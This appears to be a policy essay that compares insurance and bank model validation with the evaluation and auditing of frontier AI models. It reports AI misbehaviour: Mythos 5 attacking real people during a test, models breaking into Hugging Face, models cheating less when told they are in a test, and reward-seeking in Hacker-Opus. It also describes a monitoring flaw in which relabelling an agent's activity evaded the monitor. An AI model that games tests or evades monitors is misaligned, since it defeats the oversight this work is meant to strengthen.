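Some of the tasks should stay secret, because a developer could train its AI model on published ones, even by accident. If a model solves 90% of the published tasks but only 60% of equally hard secret ones, the lower score is the better guide to its ability, and the gap suggests that the model was trained on the published tasks or similar ones. An outside body would have to run the secret tasks, because a developer that ran them would soon know what they were.

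A shared set of tests carries the same danger as a shared capital model. If the tests leave out a harm, as OpenAI's launch tests left out flattery, every developer could pass and nobody would notice. The common tests should therefore be a minimum, and developers should keep running their own.

### One AI model for every developer to test

Giving AI models common tasks differs somewhat from giving insurers a common portfolio. When 20 insurers run their capital models on the same portfolio, they all estimate the same loss, so any difference in their results comes from their methods. The scores of five AI models on the same tasks should differ anyway, because some models are more capable than others. The scores therefore compare the AI models but show little about how well each developer evaluates its own.

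To compare the evaluations, a regulator could give every developer the same AI model and ask each to test it by its usual methods. If four developers concluded that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon and a fifth concluded that it couldn't, the fifth would have to explain its tests and its threshold. The fifth might still be right, as an unusual insurer might be.

The regulator could even train the AI model to have a particular skill and hide it, so that it knew the right answer in advance, and then see which developers found the skill. Insurance supervisors can't do this, because nobody knows the true 1-in-200 loss on a portfolio. The exercise wouldn't be perfectly fair, since developers adapt their testing tools to their own AI models, much as insurers are best at modelling the assets they own. A developer might also try harder than usual if it knew that a regulator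 was comparing it with its rivals.

### Thresholds without a common unit

Even good comparisons of AI evaluations would lack something that insurers take for granted. Every capital model produces an amount of money, and every insurer must estimate the same 1-in-200 loss. Developers choose their own capability thresholds, and describe them in words. In biology, those of OpenAI and Anthropic are close but not the same:

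| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats | Meaningfully helps a novice create one | Helps someone with basic training make one |
| New threats | Helps an expert develop one, or does the full engineering cycle alone | Replaces the rare experts needed to make one |

On these wordings, an AI model that makes an expert much faster at developing a new pathogen, but is no use without the expert, could be Critical for OpenAI and still fall below Anthropic's higher threshold, without either company having made a mistake. A regulator that counted how many AI models had reached each company's top level would be treating different levels of capability as if they were the same.

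Regulators could start by setting a reference threshold for each kind of harm and requiring developers to report results against it as well as against their own thresholds. They would have to specify who is using the AI model, how much training, money and time that person has, and how serious the harm is. They could borrow California's definition of a catastrophic risk to set the size of the harm. The natural measure would then be how much the AI model raises the chance that such a person succeeds in causing the harm.

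Suppose a small group of novices with a year and $100,000 would have a 0.1% chance of causing that much harm without the AI model and a 1% chance with it. That increase of 0.9 percentage points would exceed a reference threshold of 0.5 points. Another developer might estimate an increase of only 0.3 points, but because both would be estimating the same quantity, a supervisor could ask which assumptions accounted for the difference.

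Nobody can measure that increase in risk directly, so developers would have to infer it from tests of harmless steps and from expert judgement. The estimates might be so uncertain that a precise threshold would be falsely reassuring. Somebody would also have to decide how large an increase is acceptable. Legislators made the equivalent decision for insurers when they chose 1 in 200, but AI developers still make it for themselves.

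Cybersecurity may be the easiest place to begin, because the UK institute's exercise already produced a figure in dollars. A regulator could define a standard network and set the threshold as a dollar cost of breaking into it. The $168 figure for GPT-6.2 Astra would need correcting for the extra access. The cost would also fall whenever a developer cut its prices, so an AI model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable. That might be the right result, since attacks would have become cheaper.

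## Checking predictions against what happened

To find out whether firms are all wrong, a supervisor has to compare their predictions with what later happened, not just with each other. Statisticians call this back-testing, and it works well when a model makes many predictions that can soon be checked. An insurer's SCR is a prediction about a loss that only one year in 200 should exceed, so almost no year's results test it.

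### Ten clean years

Suppose an insurer's capital model is right. The chance that the insurer gets through ten years without a loss larger than its SCR is

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 95%.

Now suppose the capital model badly understates the risk, and the true chance of such a loss is 2% a year, four times what it should be. The chance of ten clean years is still

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Either model would probably go ten years without a breach. After such a decade, a supervisor who began with even odds on the two should put only about 54% on the good model. It would take 149 years for the bad model to have a 95% chance of at least one breach.

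A breach would be more informative. The good model has a 5% chance of at least one breach in ten years and the bad model 18%, so a supervisor who first thought the two equally likely should, after a breach, put the probability of the bad model at about 79%. But that evidence would come from a loss big enough to wipe out an insurer that held exactly its SCR, so it may come too late to protect customers.

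Pooling insurers' results adds little information about market crashes, because a crash hits them all in the same year. Twenty insurers over ten years produce 200 annual results, in which good capital models should have about one breach and the bad ones four. For crashes, though, those 200 results contain little more information than ten would. Pooling should work better for local risks, such as factory fires.

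### Banks' daily forecasts

Banks that use their own models to set capital for trading can collect evidence much faster. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, each day a bank forecasts a loss that the next day's trading should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is an "exception". In 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

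The bank compares each forecast with its actual profit or loss, and with what it would have made or lost by keeping the previous evening's positions unchanged. It counts the exceptions in each comparison separately and uses the higher total. It leaves out fees, because steady fee income could hide trading losses. A day with missing figures counts as an exception.

The total puts the bank in one of three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these boundaries, on the assumption that the days are independent:

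| True share of days that exceed the forecast | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

An accurate model therefore has about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions in a year. If supervisors rejected every model with five, they would reject many good ones. If they waited for ten, they would accept most models that produce exceptions three times as often as they should. The Basel Committee found no single cut-off that avoided both mistakes, so it created the amber zone, where the supervisor should ask for more information before acting.

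The zones also affect how much capital the bank must hold. In the green zone, the bank multiplies its modelled capital figure by 1.50. The multiplier rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise the forecast by about 13% to cover 99%, which is about the same as the increase from 1.50 to 1.70.

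Individual trading desks face a similar test. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must calculate its capital using the regulator's standardised approach instead of the model.

An insurer whose capital model has four times the right breach rate will probably still go ten years without a breach. A bank whose model has the same fault has less than a 3% chance of staying in the green zone for a single year. But the bank's test covers only daily losses, which are milder than the losses its capital is meant to cover. The capital requirement is based on longer holding periods, which the Basel Committee doesn't back-test because a bank's positions change too much over several days. The daily test is strong evidence about ordinary bad days, but the bank has to infer its risk over longer periods from it.

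### What insurers test instead

Insurers use a similar method. The PRA requires them to test the whole forecast of possible losses against experience, and that forecast also includes predictions about common events. An insurer with 12 lines of business can check how often each line's result was worse than its predicted 1-in-10 loss. Over ten years it has 120 results, and about 12 should be worse than that if its predictions are accurate.

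If the true frequency is one in five, the insurer should find about 24. A supervisor who investigates at 18 or more would wrongly suspect a good model about one time in 20 and miss the bad one about one time in 15. The insurer could learn far less from the SCR alone. These error rates assume that the results are independent, which they won't be if one storm damages homes, cars and factories.

A capital model that is right about common losses can still be wrong about rare ones. Suppose the 1-in-10 loss is £10m and the model gets this right. If losses follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the 1-in-200 loss is about £20m. If they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes extreme results more likely, it is about £36m. Even if the model has a perfect record on 1-in-10 losses, the supervisor can't tell from that record which distribution is right.

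In a stress test for rare losses, the insurer picks a severe event, such as a large storm from fifty years ago, and calculates what it would cost under today's policies. The result doesn't depend on how likely the storm is, so people who disagree about its probability can still discuss whether the damage estimate is sensible.

A reverse stress test starts by assuming that the insurer has failed and works backwards to what could have caused it. The PRA's rules require one that identifies the most probable stresses that would threaten the firm's viability. Suppose an insurer that holds exactly its SCR finds three unrelated events that would each use up all its own funds: an earthquake, a collapse in bond prices and a wave of lawsuits. Its experts expect each about once in 300 years. One of the three should therefore happen about once in 100 years, twice as often as the SCR allows, so the insurer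 knows before any of them happens that either its experts or its capital model must be wrong.

These tests rely on people to imagine the right events and give honest probabilities. They can show that an insurer's beliefs are inconsistent with each other, but they add no observations of extreme years.

### Explaining profits and explaining changes

An insurer's results in ordinary years can also reveal a risk missing from its model. Until recently, UK rules required an insurer to review the causes of its profits and losses at least once a year for each major business unit. The PRA's *Profit and Loss Attribution* rule also required it to show how the risk categories in its capital model explained them.

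Suppose an insurer loses £30m in a year, of which £12m comes from shares, £10m from storms and £8m from a jump in the price of car repairs. Its capital model has categories for shares and storms but none for repair prices. The insurer can discover this gap without waiting for a 1-in-200 year, and if a similar gap appears the next year, it should probably add the risk to the model.

Banks have a stricter version with a pass mark. Each day, a trading desk compares the profit or loss that its risk model calculates from that day's market movements with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems. The desk is in the green zone if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12, the desk is in the red zone and can no longer use the model. The Basel Committee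 uses this test to check whether a bank has simplified its risk model so much that it leaves out factors that affect profits.

The UK has replaced its rule for insurers with an annual "analysis of change", in which an insurer compares its SCR with the previous year's and explains the difference, with supporting documents. This applies to financial years ending on or after December 31, 2024. Insurers must send the analysis to the PRA for years ending on or after December 31, 2025.

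Suppose the SCR falls from £200m to £185m. The insurer explains that selling shares reduced it by £12m, new policies raised it by £7m, and a revised flood assumption reduced it by £10m. The supervisor can then ask about the £10m, since revising an assumption doesn't make floods less likely. The analysis can therefore help supervisors spot model drift, which the old rule wasn't designed to find.

On the other hand, the new analysis compares one output of the capital model with another. If the insurer left out car repair costs in both years, the omission won't appear in the explanation of the change. Insurers must still test their results against experience, which can help find such gaps, but the UK no longer has a separate rule requiring them to account for each business unit's profits. That seems a real loss for anyone worried about risks that nobody has modelled.

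### Which claims about AI can turn out wrong

Some claims in a developer's evaluations are much easier to back-test than an SCR. The easiest are claims about how often an AI model will do something in ordinary use, because a popular product produces millions of results to check them against.

OpenAI has started to make such forecasts. Researchers take recent conversations with an older AI model, stripped of identifying details, and delete the last reply. The new model writes a replacement. The researchers count how many of the new replies contain a particular kind of unwanted behaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method as a complement to the company's other safety tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*,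 presented it as an answer to three weaknesses of ordinary tests, which cover too little, don't resemble real use and are easy to recognise as tests.

OpenAI can run the same count on real conversations after the release to check the forecast. If it forecasts one bad reply in 10,000 and then checks a million replies, it should find about 100, give or take 10 or so by chance. If it finds 150, the forecast was almost certainly too low, and OpenAI could know this within days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted trends in errors correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. That is encouraging, but a trend is easier to predict than a rate, because a forecast that errors will become less common is right whether they fall by 5% or 95%.

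The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If a service handles 100 million messages a day, something that happens once in a million messages will happen 100 times a day without appearing in the forecast. Users may also ask a more capable AI model for things they never asked the old one. And if the software that counts bad replies misses a certain kind of lie, it will miss that lie both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate. This is less of a problem for insurers because the outcomes they count are mostly amounts of money.

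Claims that an AI model can't do something are harder to check, because a model that hasn't done it yet may still succeed later. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, pointed out that such claims assume that a model that fails a harmless test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands in for. They wanted regulators to make developers state and justify assumptions like this. They also noted that evaluators had no track record of accurate forecasts, and might not get one before AI models became dangerous. OpenAI's method begins to build a track record for predicting everyday misbehaviour, but not catastrophes.

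The vaguest claims can't turn out wrong. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic assessed its overall alignment risk (the risk that the AI model acts against its developer's intentions) as low. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Nobody can tell whether this contradicts the assessment, because there is no way to work out afterwards what "low" meant.

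Even a rough probability would help. If a developer puts the chance of such an incident within six months of release at 2%, one incident doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But if developers make the same forecast for ten AI models and three of them have incidents, that is strong evidence against the forecasts. The chance of three or more would be about one in 1,200 if the forecasts were right and the incidents independent. A supervisor could therefore ask for probabilities now and start scoring them in a few years.

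### What incident records can show

A supervisor needs a reliable record of incidents to score forecasts. Insurers get one almost automatically, because a customer whose roof blows off has a strong reason to file a claim. When an AI agent exceeds its permissions, there may be no victim who knows about it, and the company best placed to notice has some reason not to report it.

An incident can also fall outside everything the developer predicted, as the July break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is trying to become the kind of embedded evaluator it recommends, but the point about timing is fair. OpenAI's deployment forecasts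 cover how AI models behave with users after release, so the break-in is not evidence for or against them, just as a fire in an insurer's own office would not test its forecast for hail. The break-in does show that someone should also have been forecasting the AI models' behaviour inside the company.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard the developer looks. After four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations of Claude, Anthropic searched its records for others. An outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet although Claude had been told it had no access. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

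The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one is probably better than that. One that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time, so Anthropic could easily have missed one incident in five. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because the four incidents had much in common and a different kind might be harder to spot.

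AISI took a similar approach when it looked for cheating in its own tests. It checked its monitor against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many the monitor missed, and treated its final count as a lower bound. A supervisor should probably treat every developer's count as a lower bound too, and be careful when comparing counts, because a company that reports ten incidents after a thorough search may be safer than one that reports two after hardly looking.

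Incident counts also need a denominator. Four incidents in a thousand test runs would be more alarming than four in a hundred million. Insurers know how many houses they cover, so they can turn 50 fires into a rate. Developers should report how many runs they searched, which tools the AI models had and how long each run lasted, since an agent that works for a day has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question.

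Incidents at different organisations can still reveal a shared weakness. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its July incident as one of several across the sector in which agents did things during evaluations that their operators hadn't intended. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. No one can calculate a breach rate from so few cases, but if several testers wrongly assumed that their test environments would contain the agents, other testers should check theirs.

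### A laboratory trial of help with biology

Developers can run an experiment on a harmless version of the work needed to make a biological weapon, and compare the result with what people expected from their AI models' test scores. They need this substitute because they can't check those expectations by waiting to see whether a model helps someone make a real weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial yet published. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them all internet access. They also gave 77 of them, chosen at random, leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five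 laboratory tasks without instruction from staff. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

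Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27.0% of novices would succeed with AI and 12.0% without it, and both figures were much too high. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people should have finished, and a result as low as four would have been extremely unlikely. The trial therefore clearly refuted the forecast success rates.

The trial did not refute the forecast of how much AI would help. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Insurers face the same problem, because rare outcomes provide little data for testing a prediction.

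Like insurers, Hong and colleagues dealt with this partly by looking at milder outcomes. On growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A combined analysis of all five tasks, planned only after the main results were in, suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped people get further, but that doesn't mean it would have helped them finish.

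AI models that did very well on written biology tests were thus of modest use to beginners in the laboratory. Some of the gap may come from the participants. They got four hours of training in using the models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source. More practised users might do better. A developer that treats a model as High because of written tests may therefore be overestimating the danger, although that is safer than underestimating it.

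The result also went out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared six months later, developers had released stronger AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. Citing it as evidence that Astra is harmless would be a mistake. A supervisor could learn more from such trials by having developers repeat them regularly with the same tasks, to show at least whether the help was increasing. The tasks should include some that beginners often complete, because otherwise the next trial will have the same statistical weakness.

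### When an AI model recognises the test

All of these comparisons depend on the thing under test behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Modelling a storm doesn't change the storm, but an AI model may well detect that it is being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and could then behave differently. Insurance has no real counterpart to this. People sometimes become careless once they are insured, but this happens in real life, where the insurer can count the claims.

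Recent AI models are often good at recognizing evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so testers can't rely on an AI model to mention its suspicions.

Monitoring AI agents in real use could make up for some of this, but it is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

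If an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. Ordinarily, a tester could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it recognised 800 of the tests and would have behaved well in those anyway, only the other 200 are informative, and the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour.

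Some evidence suggests that AI models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that took only a couple of days and whose results are tentative. Adding a line that told Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7% on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) had already reported other experiments in which suppressing an AI model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

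Safety tests can make AI models look either better or worse than they are, so a supervisor can't rely on a correction that works in only one direction, like the Basel multiplier for banks. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six AI models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose lowered it. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may proceed despite a warning that it would have respected in real use.

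An AI model can also mistake reality for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers concluded that evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning suggests it thought nothing was real. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by saying that the model thought it was in a test.

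Developers should report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, as well as how often that awareness occurs. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the system card gave little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to adjust the test results.

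More realistic tests should help. AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which people use AI agents, and OpenAI replays conversations with the same aim. The most direct check is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has started to track the gap between the two, and a supervisor could ask every developer for this comparison. But it works only for behaviour common enough to appear in real use, so it can't correct a test of whether a model helps with a biological weapon, because nobody has real cases to compare.

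## Independent validation and the duties of the board

An insurer's modellers can run every test of their capital model and still explain away a bad result because they built it. The PRA therefore wants other people to examine the model and the insurer's directors to understand the findings.

### Justifying a capital model and validating it

The PRA's supervisory statement SS17/16 expects insurers to keep justification and validation separate. The insurer justifies the model as part of building it, by showing that its methods are sound and that its assumptions allow for uncertainty. Independent reviewers validate the model by checking whether the design is still appropriate and how the results compare with experience.

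The insurer's modellers might justify their assumed standard deviation of £15m for flood claims by explaining why the last 20 years of claims are a fair guide to next year. A validator might leave out five unusually dry years, find that the standard deviation rises to £18m, and report that the capital for floods would rise from £38.6m to £46.4m. The modellers' explanation could be sensible, but only the validator's test shows how much the capital figure depends on the choice of years. The PRA warns that directors who see mostly justification may be unable to challenge the key assumptions.

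Under the PRA's rules, validators must be "free from influence" by the people who build and run the capital model, but they can still be employees of the insurer. A validation team would presumably fail this test if the head of modelling set its bonuses, but it could pass if it reported to the chief risk officer.

Much of what OpenAI published about Astra's biology tests justifies the company's choices, such as its selection of four tests of laboratory skill. A validator would add that the number of thresholds Astra passed depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Readers can work that out only because OpenAI published both sets of scores.

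### What validators have to cover

The rules specify what a validation cycle must include, and most of it has a fairly direct equivalent for AI:

| Part of the cycle | Question about a capital model | Question about an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Do the results match experience, and does the design still suit the business? | Does the AI model behave in use as the tests predicted? |
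| Statistical testing | Is the resulting capital requirement appropriate? | Do the scores separate dangerous AI models from harmless ones? |
| Stability | Which assumptions move the SCR most? | Would another prompt or counting rule change the decision? |
| Data | Are the data accurate, complete and appropriate? | Did the AI model see the questions in training? |
| Coverage | Which risks within the model's scope does it leave out? | Which harms does no test cover? |
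| Stress tests | What would most probably ruin the insurer? | Which failures together would let a dangerous AI model through? |

If a key assumption has a large effect on the SCR, the insurer must be able to explain why, and how it takes this into account in its decisions. Key assumptions include expert judgements and "future management actions", the steps the insurer expects to take after something goes wrong. For example, an insurer might assume that it would sell shares early in a crash, which lowers its modelled loss. A validator should ask whether the insurer could find buyers at that point.

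AI developers make similar assumptions. A developer might accept a risk because it expects to withdraw a faulty AI model within a day. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it, so a validator would ask why the next withdrawal would be faster.

### Writing down where the model fails

An insurer has to be specific when it documents where its capital model doesn't work effectively. For example, it might write that the storm component is unreliable when two storms hit within a month, because the component treats every building as undamaged when the second storm arrives. An underwriter can use that to decide when to stop trusting the figure, but would learn almost nothing from "results are subject to uncertainty."

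*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that belongs in such a record. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, an AI model that pursued reward in training, yet the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Whenever Anthropic relies on a clean result from those evaluations, it should mention this miss and explain what other evidence it has.

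Publishing a full record is riskier for an AI developer than for an insurer, whose entry about storms can't help anyone cause one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and took it outside the monitoring. Until the developer fixes a flaw like that, publishing a description of it would show people how to evade the monitor. The validator, the board and the regulator should get the details, and the public should get a summary.

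### What directors must be able to explain

An insurer's board must approve the application to use a capital model and every application for a major change. The directors and the people who run the firm must also understand:

- how the capital model works in outline and fits into the business
- which risks it covers and which it leaves out
- its general method
- its limitations
- how much it reduces the SCR for diversification
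- the expert judgements that matter most

Managers need more detail about the parts they use in their own areas. Supervisors can ask about any of this when they interview non-executive directors for the use test.

Suppose supervisors ask a director about the insurer whose capital requirement is 128.1 with a correlation of zero and 142.8 with a correlation of 0.25. A good answer would be that the board knows the difference of 14.7 depends on a judgement about whether market losses and claims rise together, that the validators doubted that judgement, and that the insurer holds an extra 20 in case they are right. A director who can say only that the consultants were happy has not understood the capital model, even if the director knows insurance well.

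The PRA also expects evidence that the board has challenged the validation, considered quantifying the model's limitations, and acted on them. Directors should influence the design of the validation, hear from people other than the model's developers, and follow each problem until someone resolves it. A supervisor can compare the validation report with the summary that went to the board, and should ask who left out any problems that appear only in the report.

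The PRA's rules on internal models require board approval at particular moments, but they don't themselves require a yearly signature. Where a supervisor asks for an annual attestation, a named director or senior manager confirms in writing that the capital model still meets the requirements. The signature proves little about the model, but it makes someone responsible for asking whether the model still meets them. The supervisor can check the attestation by asking what the signatory read before signing, which problems were still open, and why those problems didn't prevent the signature.

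An AI developer's attestation should refer to a particular AI model and its known failures, because a general statement that the company takes safety seriously would be useless to a regulator. A director signing an attestation for Astra should be able to say which of OpenAI's safety conclusions depend on the monitor that missed most of Astra's deliberate errors.

### Parts bought from outside

Many insurers buy catastrophe models, software that simulates thousands of possible storms or earthquakes and estimates the damage to the properties an insurer covers. The PRA holds the parts of a capital model that an insurer buys to the same standard as the parts it builds, so the insurer must understand the bought parts and their limitations well enough to provide "meaningful challenge". It must also be able to explain how they help the model meet the rules.

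Suppose a vendor's software estimates that five past storms should have cost an insurer £200m, but the insurer paid £260m. The insurer may cover more old roofs than the software assumes, in which case it should adjust the results. If it attributes the 30% gap to bad luck instead, it needs to show why. It can't just tell the supervisor that the vendor is respected or keeps its methods secret.

AI developers also buy or borrow parts of their evaluations. An outside partner built the four cybersecurity evaluations in which a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet. Under the insurance rule, Anthropic would have to answer for that error as if its own staff had made it, and should have checked that the tests were cut off from the internet before starting them.

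The rule would also be useful when a developer uses somebody else's AI model to grade answers. The developer could ask people to re-mark 200 of the answers. If these reviewers disagree with the model on 20, the true score could be as much as ten percentage points higher or lower than the reported one. A model reported to be six points below a capability threshold could therefore be above it.

### When the firm pays its critics

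Insurers pay their validators, whether employees or consultants. A finding that raises the SCR costs the insurer money, so managers have a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer. The independence rule protects validators from the modellers, but the same insurer usually pays both.

The problem gets worse if a firm can choose its reviewer after hearing their views. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. A firm that hires one at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. A firm that consults all three and publishes the most favourable opinion has a chance of

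1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

None of the reviewers has to be dishonest for this to happen.

In insurance, the supervisor limits the damage from poor validation by reading the validation report, questioning the directors and comparing the results with other insurers'. A consultant who misses something obvious may also lose other clients. These checks work best against careless reviews, and a competent validator who gives the employer the benefit of every doubt would be much harder to catch.

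### Three designs for AI developers

Researchers have proposed several ways to give AI developers something like an insurer's validators. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing the reviewers inside the company. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board and could bring in outside specialists. The auditors would examine the AI models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and security) and the company's decision-making.

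Gomez and colleagues explain why auditors need to look at all three. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written risk registers and policies for handling incidents but hadn't fixed known security flaws. An auditor who read only the policies might have concluded that the company was well prepared.

Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to whatever they need, although developers might limit or monitor their access to model weights. They can also see how the company works from day to day. But they depend on the company for their pay, and outsiders may regard their reports as the company assessing itself. An auditor recruited from a safety team would also need a cooling-off period before reviewing controls they had helped design.

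The usual yearly audit cycle may also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of a major AI model release roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. They suggest more frequent reviews for the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose outside auditors who would check a company's safety claims and its practices as a whole. They define four levels of assurance:

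- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
- **Level 2** involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **Level 3** would take still less on trust, but isn't yet feasible.
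- **Level 4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

An insurer's validators would probably come closest to level 2. They see far more than an outsider, but they can't prove that nobody has hidden anything from them. The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a few days of questions to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true, a change that a yearly certificate would not reveal.

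They call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors, for disclosure of financial relationships, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They would also create a body to audit the auditors. These proposals don't settle who should pay. Funding audits through a levy on developers and having a regulator choose the auditor would at least take that choice away from the company under review, though the regulator would need to know which auditors were good.

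Charnock and colleagues propose the most extensive access. Embedded assessors would normally work in the developer's offices, with about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Two trials in 2026 show both the value of such access and how limited it still is. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found the labelling flaw and several other weaknesses. METR said some of these would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

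In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days on site but were given six. They couldn't put questions to the AI model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could also remove almost any confidential information from the public report.

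| | Gomez and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The developer | Undecided, but they want alternatives to the audited company | Undecided, but pay must not depend on the findings |
| Access | Unrestricted in principle, with safeguards for the most sensitive material | Confidential records, staff and AI models' internals, depending on the level | Comparable to that of employees doing similar work |
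| Who gets the findings | The board | The board and executives in full, sometimes regulators, and the public in summary | The developer, the public at least quarterly, and the board or government if serious problems persist |

These designs could work together. Internal auditors could follow a problem for years, and embedded assessors could check whether the auditors had been too lenient. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details from a public report, but not merely embarrassing findings. This would be more open than insurance, where the validation report normally stays between the insurer and its supervisor. The added openness seems right while most AI regulators can't reject an evaluation themselves.

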